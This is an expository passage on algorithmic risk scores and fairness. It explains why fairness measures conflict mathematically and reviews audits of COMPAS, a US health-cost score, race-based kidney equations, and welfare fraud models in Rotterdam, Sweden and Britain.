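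The people being scored also respond to incentives. US officials once considered allocating kidneys by the years of life a transplant would add. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which would have weakened people's incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

### Against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that these mechanisms are a reason not to build one class of system, rather than engineering problems to fix one at a time. They call this class predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers COMPAS but excludes benefit rules written by hand, which do not use machine learning, and crime forecasts by district, which do not predict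 outcomes for individuals.

The review covered 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones. Three of its seven objections concern proxies, unrepresentative data and gaming.

- A good prediction may not identify a good decision. One student may be likely to leave college because she is struggling, and another because he is moving to a different city. Tutoring would help only the first. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, take up this gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.
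- Individual lives are hard to predict. In one experiment, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, and so did a formula with two inputs.
- Differences in error rates between groups can reflect real inequalities that no adjustment to the model will remove.
- A proper appeal requires explanations and staff, which use up the savings that justified the software.

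Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show otherwise before anyone uses them. They say only that a system sold as accurate, fair and efficient must be all three, so their conclusion does not rely on a contested theory of legitimacy.

For COMPAS and the Allegheny score, the researchers found concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, they found only partial or circumstantial evidence of all seven, which they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so the results cannot show how common the flaws are elsewhere. These limits weaken a claim about the burden of proof less than a claim that every system fails, because the developers hold most of the missing evidence.

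The presumption can also be overcome. In their liver essay, the same four researchers accept that somebody must rank the patients, that health is more predictable than crime, and that the scheme saved more lives than the one it replaced. They want to repair the score, for instance by collecting longer follow-up data or by adjusting it towards an age distribution that society considers fair. Elsewhere they suggest broad categories, as in the early distribution of Covid-19 vaccines, or lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though they admit that a lottery would be unsuitable for setting bail.

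### Judging people as individuals

Another objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model only generalises from earlier cases, so Binns argues that only human judgment can serve this ideal. Individual justice differs from what computer scientists call individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar scores. Binns (2019) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual fairness relies on the comparisons that individual justice rejects.

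*Beyond “Fairness”* (Sabera, 2025) applies the idea to punishment, using the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating someone as an individual. On this account, officials must give weight to the choices the person has made and recognise that the person can still choose differently. Using statistics is acceptable if it meets both conditions. Sabera argues that extra punishment for a predicted crime cannot meet them, because nobody has committed that crime and the defendant may yet decide against it. She would allow detention in rare cases for highly suspicious acts that threaten grave harm, but not for belonging to a risky group.

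The philosopher Renée Jorgensen disagrees, arguing that the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. She concludes that courts may use predictions if the factors are within a person's control and open to public criticism, and if any unavoidable extra burden brings that person enough benefit in return. Sabera replies that control is hard to establish. For example, COMPAS includes questions about a defendant's friends, and although he chose them, his neighbourhood limited whom he could choose.

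Binns and Wang both face the obvious reply that officials generalise too. A judge who thinks that young men with this sort of record usually reoffend is also using a statistical class, drawn from cases she remembers. No judge could set bail if generalising were always wrong, because even the merits of a single case depend on generalisations. A missed court date, for example, suggests a risk of flight only because of what other people did after missing theirs.

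Part of Binns's argument survives, because a human decision-maker can respond to a fact that nobody foresaw, although a tired or prejudiced one may not. The Public Safety Assessment uses only nine factors, while a judge can hear that the defendant missed court because his daughter was being born. Binns also recognises that people may apply their judgment unevenly. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to research quoted by Narayanan, because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than before to a greater degree than judges in racially mixed cities.

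Sabera's objection still fully holds, but it applies to judges with or without software. A judge who adds two years to a sentence on a hunch about the offender's future departs from what the offender deserves as much as one who adds them because of a score. The objection has much less force in healthcare. Patients on the liver list are not being punished, and since one liver cannot go to everyone, doctors have to compare patients to decide who gets it.

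The reply also exposes a gap in Wang and colleagues' argument. If untrained people predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, its developers have overstated its value, but that doesn't show that judges do better. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. An agency that applied their test only to new software could keep a worse procedure because nobody had asked its staff to justify it.

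Consistency, the main advantage claimed for software, is valuable only if the rule is sound. Individual surgeons would probably have made different mistakes about patients with cancer, and some of those patients would have received livers. The score had the same error across the country for about three years. But because the error was consistent, researchers could find it by running simulated patients through the formula, and the health service could correct it for everyone at once.

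## Theory: why fairness measures conflict

A system that applies one rule to everybody can still make more mistakes about one group than about another. In 2016, journalists and the company behind COMPAS disagreed over whether the score was biased against Black defendants, and each side had a measure of fairness that supported it. Two papers then showed that the measures conflict for mathematical reasons, so a better model would not normally reconcile them.

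### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied a court that flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. One standard of fairness requires a flag to have the same predictive value in both groups. Another requires both groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates. An equation connects the two standards, using the same four measures as the example of 1,000 benefit claimants, calculated separately for each group: the base rate (p), the predictive value (PPV), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The outcome here is rearrest after release, and 1 − FNR is the detection rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags.

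The equation comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the predictive value is 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

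FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the benefit model that flagged Ruth, the equation gives 1/9 × 72/28 × 0.7 = 0.2, which matches the 20% counted from the table of claimants.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, any difference in their false positive rates must come from the base rate, p, and the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, which makes PPV 100%.

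Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and we know whom police would rearrest after release. In each group, 60% of the defendants flagged as high risk would be rearrested (the predictive value), and 60% of those who would be rearrested are flagged (the detection rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
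| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| Correctly left alone | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

If the court lowered group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, the detection rate in group A would, by the equation, fall to 26%. The court would flag 215 people instead of 500 and miss 371 people with the outcome instead of 200. It could not raise group B's false positive rate to 40% instead at that predictive value, because even a detection rate of 100% would only bring it to 29%.

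Alternatively, the court could keep both detection rates at 60% and let the predictive value change. To reach a false positive rate of 40% in group B, it would have to flag 280 people wrongly, in addition to the 180 it flags correctly. A flag would then be right 60% of the time in group A but only 39% of the time in group B. The court can equalise any two of the three quantities, but not all three.

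Small differences in predictive values between groups can ease the conflict. Chouldechova used COMPAS data from Florida, in which the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She found that letting the predictive values differ by as little as five percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates. She suggests that accepting such a difference may be the best compromise in at least some cases.

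### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
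3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The proof assumes that everyone belongs to one of two groups and either has the outcome or does not. It also assumes that whoever sets the scores knows how often the outcome occurs among people with each combination of recorded facts. Real developers know less than this, because they have to estimate those frequencies. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

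The main steps are short. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people with the outcome: 100 people with a score of 0.3 contribute 30 to the total, and 30 of them have the outcome. The scores in group A must therefore add up to 500, and those in group B to 300. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If both averages are the same in the two groups, then:

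Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and the second gives x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

The only other exception is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. A court could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would not help it decide whom to release. A more informative score that also meets all three conditions may or may not exist.

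Even meeting the conditions approximately is hard. If each may be off by 1%, the bound that Kleinberg and colleagues proved still requires either base rates within about 10.5 percentage points of each other or an average score of at least about 0.895 for people with the outcome. The base rates of groups A and B differ by 20 points, so the groups would need the high average score.

The result also applies outside criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Either the test's probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, or the average score for healthy people differs between the sexes, or the average score for carriers does.

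### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem establishes which condition a court should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The conflict also depends on how strictly one defines the conditions. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker condition, Spanning, which every calibrated score meets, and shows that Spanning is compatible with equal error rates even outside the trivial cases.

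The theorems also do not show that the recorded base rates are true. Suppose 60% of people in both groups commit a new crime, but police arrest five in six of the offenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example, although the groups behave identically. An auditor would also count the 300 offenders in group B who were not arrested as people who committed no new crime. Chouldechova warns that undetected crime could distort fairness tests in this way. She cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

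The US Supreme Court faced this problem long before risk software was common. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21 by pointing out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the statistics, suggesting that police arrested reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

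A common response is to predict only arrests for violent crime, which many researchers think depend less on police habits. This may make the base rates more trustworthy, but the fairness measures will still conflict if those rates differ between groups.

### Which measure should give way

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that officials should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone, even if error rates then differ between groups.

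This policy could have produced the results for groups A and B. Suppose everyone the court flags has a 60% risk, while everyone else has a 40% risk in group A and a 17% risk in group B. A court that detains people whose risk is above 50% treats people with equal risk the same way, yet its false positive rate is 40% for group A and 17% for group B. The rates differ because they depend on everyone in a group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

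Equalising the error rates can then mean treating individuals perversely. To give group B a false positive rate of 40% without changing its detection rate, the court would have to release 64 people with a 60% risk and detain 224 people with a 17% risk, which would benefit neither group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration guarantees fairness either. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Removing protected characteristics from a model can also be unfair. Women are less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime, so a score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for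 men and women for this reason.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a stronger claim in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines 40 people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly divided between two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
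| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm's predictions are as good as anyone could make, and it ignores which room a person is in. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical tests of fairness that Hedden considers, passing only calibration, even though the base rates are equal. He concludes that none of the ten it fails is necessary for a fair algorithm, although failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

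The example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It does not show that a real bail score is fair, because the coins are unrelated to the rooms, whereas race affects where people live, how police treat them and what their records contain. Hedden acknowledges these differences. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

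The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) puts more weight on errors. She argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive value concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about what the official does. Two officials can hold the same belief and rightly act differently. Airport staff search travellers on a slight suspicion because a missed terrorist could kill many people, but juries need strong proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects the weight placed on each kind of harm, and Hellman thinks those weights should be the same for every group.

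Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the two error rates. In the example, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 40 to 40 in group A and 17 to 40 in group B. This makes it look as if the court cares less about wrongly detaining people from group A. She accepts that this impression can be misleading, since the ratio also depends on base rates. But she argues that a gap in the ratio between a historically mistreated group and others gives officials a reason to investigate.

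The first is whether the data are accurate, and the second is whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them.

Chouldechova shows that if a flag lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average sentences of people without the outcome differ between the two groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, people in group A who would never be rearrested serve 2.7 months more, on average, than their counterparts in group B, even though the score is calibrated.

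Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, objects that the count should also include potential victims, who often belong to the same racial group as the offender. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Unprepared men who never took it might gain because they would face less competition for jobs, but the exam would still be unfair to the men who took it. Her reply holds for fairness between the people being scored, but a legislature choosing a bail policy would still have to consider potential victims.

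These writers disagree less than their preferred measures suggest. None of them thinks that unequal error rates prove unfairness, and all accept that biased records can corrupt a score. They mainly disagree about what officials owe to people whose risk really is higher because of past injustice, and no statistic can settle that question. The disagreement can matter less if officials change what happens to people who are flagged. Hellman endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to give high-risk defendants more support and opportunities instead of jail, which would make a higher false positive rate matter much less.

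### Equal treatment that nobody should receive

If the court equalised both error rates by changing whom it detains in group B, it would wrongly detain 480 people instead of 320. An audit that compared only error rates would report an improvement.

Narayanan raises a more general version of this problem by asking whether using COMPAS would be just if journalists had found no racial disparity. Defendants could still object that the state was jailing them for crimes they had not committed, or that they could not understand or challenge their scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such objections non-comparative because they concern how the state treats a person, regardless of how it treats anyone else.

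Narayanan argues that the focus on comparisons has helped some vendors avoid harder questions. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance at all.

Still, comparing groups sometimes exposes a fault that officials can fix. British police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks fairness measures can serve as diagnostics, but that developers should never treat them as constraints a system must satisfy. This is also the most sensible reading of the theorems. A gap between groups gives officials a reason to examine the whole decision, and they should not stop examining it just because they find no gap.

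### Performance and scarcity

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, examined how much performance an agency must give up for a given gain in fairness. They considered every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a given set of facts and looked for those on the Pareto frontier. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is fairer without performing worse, or performs better without being less fair.

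For a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules provably set a separate threshold for each group. This is true however engineers build the system, and a model can end up with such a rule even without access to group membership. The single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel favour is therefore generally not the best choice for an agency that wants to narrow a gap between groups.

Depending on the measure, some of the best rules may favour people who are less likely to succeed. For instance, a bank that wanted the same repayment rate among approved borrowers in two groups could turn away the safest applicants from the group that repays more often, because approving them would push that group's rate above the other's.

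The frontier could help in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an agency could have achieved its aim with less inequality. An expert needs good estimates of how risk is distributed in each group to locate the frontier, so biased arrest records would distort this analysis too.

When a service is scarce, large gaps can arise even without prediction errors. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of allocating services such as housing. Under strict ranking, an agency serves the highest category first and moves down until nothing is left. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the supply.

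Suppose 1,000 homeless people are split equally between groups X and Y. The agency puts 200 people, all from group X, in its urgent category and the other 800 in a standard category. With weighted shares, it reserves a third of homes for urgent cases. Everyone within a category has the same chance of getting a home.

| Homes available | Strict ranking: share housed in X and Y | Weighted shares: share housed in X and Y |
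|---|---|---|
| 600 | 70% and 50% | 70% and 50% |
| 240 | 43% and 5% | 28% and 20% |
| 208 | 41% and 1% | 24% and 17% |

With 600 homes, the methods give identical results. As the number of homes falls, group X's advantage grows from 1.4 times to about 41 times under strict ranking but stays at 1.4 times under weighted shares. Moon and Guha prove that the ratio under strict ranking can grow without limit. The choice of measure also matters here, because the gap under strict ranking only doubles in percentage points, from 20 to about 40.

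Strict ranking can be fair even when the ratio is large. If the urgent cases really are urgent, group X should get more homes. With 240 homes, the weighted method leaves 120 of the 200 urgent people without one. But an agency that tests its ranking when homes are plentiful could badly underestimate the gap that a shortage would produce.

The number of homes is also a choice. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by serving more people than by improving the model that ranks them. In the example, increasing the supply from 240 homes to 600 raises group Y's chance under strict ranking from 5% to 50%. Giving group Y all 240 of the original homes would raise its chance only to 48%.

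## Statistical audits of scores in use

The fairness theorems imply a gap between groups whenever recorded base rates differ, but do not show how large it will be in a real court or hospital. To measure it, an auditor collects the scores an agency gave in a past period, allows time for the outcomes to occur, matches each person to later records, and counts the right and wrong flags for each group.

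An audit's findings depend heavily on which record it uses to measure the outcome. If auditors use the model's own target variable, they can test only how well the model predicts that variable. They need a better measure of need or illness to also test whether the developers chose a suitable target.

### COMPAS in Broward County

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit by ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom. Its journalists requested every COMPAS score that Broward County, Florida, had given in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. From 18,610 people, the journalists kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. The outcome they measured was a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets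 and arrests for missing court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted people as flagged if they scored above 4, which the software labels medium or high risk.

The table shows the results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the final comparison.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
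| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) bases its story on error rates, but opens with two people, each arrested over about $80 worth of goods. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse. Any score that is right about 60% of the time will produce such pairs, including pairs with the races reversed, so the evidence of a racial pattern has to come from the error rates in the table.

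The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), cited the predictive values in defense of the scores. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the journalists ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that the scores are equally accurate for both. Neither side had miscounted, since the theorems predict that equal predictive values will come with different error rates when base rates differ. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the rhetoric of the dispute, treats the choice of error measure as one of its strategies.

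ProPublica also reported a result that the theorems do not explain. Among defendants of the same age group and sex, with similar records and the same later outcome, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe called the regression behind this result misspecified. The result is hard to interpret because COMPAS uses facts that the regression left out, and some of them may help to predict rearrest. However, ProPublica also found that Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants in every risk category. If the scores exaggerated Black defendants' risk of rearrest, the opposite should have happened. Neither result can show how much of the difference in rearrest comes from policing.

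The clearest fault in the data is that the same label meant a lower risk for women than for men. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

COMPAS scores were weak predictors of reoffending for everyone. They correctly predicted which of two defendants would reoffend sooner 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Only 20% of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

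### What reanalyses changed

Other researchers have since reused the Broward data many times. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that a given score corresponded to much the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, and rejected the charge of bias. Their result supports the vendor on calibration but does not remove the gap in error rates.

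*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica prepared its data. Among people with less than two years of follow-up after the county scored them, the journalists kept those with a new arrest and dropped those without one. This raised the two-year rearrest rate in the data from about 36% to 45%.

ProPublica's mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it inflated the predictive value, the measure COMPAS's vendor preferred, because that depends on the mix of outcomes. With a base rate of 36% and ProPublica's overall error rates, a flag would be right about 52% of the time instead of 61%.

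COMPAS's vendor, equivant, has also disputed the finding that untrained people predict rearrest about as well as the score does. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that the researchers described the score as using 137 inputs, when most of those are questions about a defendant's needs that are not used to predict risk. The correction clarifies how the score works but does not change its accuracy, which depends on its predictions rather than the number of inputs.

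*The Biased Algorithm* (2019) extended the audit to Hispanic defendants, because tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for others, and reported evidence of disparate impact. Yet in ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. A tool can give Hispanic defendants low scores on average and still rank their risk poorly, so an auditor who checked only for harsh scores could miss the problem.

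The data come from one county and are more than a decade old, so none of this work shows how COMPAS performs elsewhere or today. Courts in other states also used the score, including in sentencing, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed within limits in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

### New York judges against a model

A court that drops a weak score goes back to relying on judges, so judges' errors need an audit too. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) attempted one in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on some of the released defendants to predict who would miss court, then tested it on others.

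Judges had trouble recognising the riskiest people. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the top 1% for risk, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. If judges had reliably spotted the safer defendants in this group, the people they released should have missed court much less often. Judges may still have had good reasons to release some of them, such as a sick child at home.

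It is harder to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. These people's outcomes were all known, so the comparison did not require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. The model then chose which of these people to jail, one after another, until its release rate fell to that of the stricter judges. It could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing fewer additional people.

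The estimates mentioned earlier, a 24.7% cut in crime or a 41.9% cut in jailing, come from a simulation in which the model also releases people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The researchers tested rearrest separately and found reductions there too, and the model could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

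This is good evidence that many judges ranked defendants poorly. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the model, because judges could still ignore it. Since 2020, New York law has ruled out money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so many of the defendants in the data would now be released without any prediction.

### A health score checked against illness

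An auditor of COMPAS has no better record of crime than arrests, but hospitals hold test results and diagnoses as well as bills. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on these records to study a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score did not take race into account. It predicted the cost of care, as the invented hospital that turned away Maria did.

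Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal healthcare costs, so the score was close to calibrated for cost, its target. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. They had higher blood pressure and less well-controlled diabetes, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients.

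To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation.

They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable.

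| Target variable | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the main result by repeating the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

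Few audits both find a fault and test a remedy. This one did, and its remedy needed no racial quota or separate thresholds. But the remedy relies on a count of chronic conditions, which gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure and misses undiagnosed illnesses. Those are probably more common among people with poor access to care. If so, the true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

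### Race in kidney estimates

Some biased formulas include race as an explicit input. Laboratories estimate how well kidneys filter blood by entering a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, into an equation. An equation that many US laboratories adopted after 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

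This affected access to transplants. In the United States, an adult who is not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once the estimate falls to 20 or below. When the equation gave a white patient an estimate of 18, it gave a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level 20.9. The white patient could therefore start building up waiting time at once, but the Black patient could not start until their kidney function got worse.

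Doctors can also measure filtration directly by injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which gives auditors an unusually good outcome to check estimates against. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison. The figures are median errors, in the same units as the threshold of 20.

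| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation, which leaves out race, has a larger difference in error between Black patients and others (7.5 points) than the equation it replaced (3.2 points), but the error now brings Black patients to a transplant list earlier instead of later. An equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, is more accurate and narrows the difference. These figures come from participants with all levels of kidney function, so the errors near a score of 20 may be smaller.

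In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 equation. In July 2022, the US transplant network barred hospitals from using race in the calculation. It also gave them a year, beginning in January 2023, to find Black candidates whose waiting time would have started earlier without the multiplier and to have that time backdated.

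By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, according to United Network for Organ Sharing figures reported by the Associated Press. Some would have received one anyway, and since kidneys are scarce, each person who moved up the list moved others down. Besides correcting the formula for future patients, the network restored waiting time to people the old formula had held back, which agencies seldom do after an audit.

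### Welfare models in Rotterdam and Sweden

Auditors of fraud scores have poorer records to work with, because an agency finds fraud only where it looks. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 people on welfare each year to decide whom to investigate. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues (2023) obtained the model itself for *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, an investigation by Wired and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model had 315 inputs and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

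Because the journalists had the model, they could change one fact about an imaginary claimant and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions. The model had also learned to predict an outcome that included both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes, so it could score people who struggle with forms as likely cheats.

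This method gives a clearer picture of what the model responds to than any comparison of real claimants, who differ in many ways at once. It does not measure how many people the city wrongly investigated. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after its audit office warned that the model could produce biased results. Amsterdam later built a model meant to avoid such faults and tested it in a pilot.

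Auditors in Sweden also had data on outcomes. The Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who stay home with a sick child, and it used a model to select applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed about 6,000 applicants whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected most of them, but the agency had picked some at random. The random cases make it possible to estimate how common errors and fraud are in each group, including among people the model would not have selected.

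*Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) reports that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and more often selected them wrongly. Sweden's inspectorate for social insurance had concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat applicants equally. The agency disagreed and kept using the model until 2025, when it stopped while the country's data protection authority was investigating.

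### Britain's audit of its own model

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published the audit of its advances model itself, though only after years of pressure from campaigners. It analysed requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group, it calculated how likely the model was to refer a request to staff, and how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that staff refused the request. DWP published both figures as ratios to those of a comparison group, and considers any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

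| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The referral ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data because few people of that age can claim the benefit.

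The nationality figures show the same conflict as the COMPAS dispute. The model meets the COMPAS vendor's standard, because a referral is about equally likely to be right for both groups. But if the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff refuse 28 of those 100 (the same predictive value as in Ruth's case), the ratios imply 227 referrals per 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals. Staff would refuse about 62 of those 227. The model would therefore make 72 needless referrals per 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 165 per 1,000 from non-UK nationals. DWP treated the nationality result as a fault and said it would retrain the model.

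DWP's test for a fault is strange, however. DWP calls the outcome "good" when both ratios lie on the same side of 1. Couples pass because the model refers them slightly less often than single people, and those referrals are only about a quarter as likely to be correct. That gap in predictive value is larger than the one for people aged 55 to 65, which DWP did single out. If DWP had also considered the size of the ratios, it would have flagged both groups.

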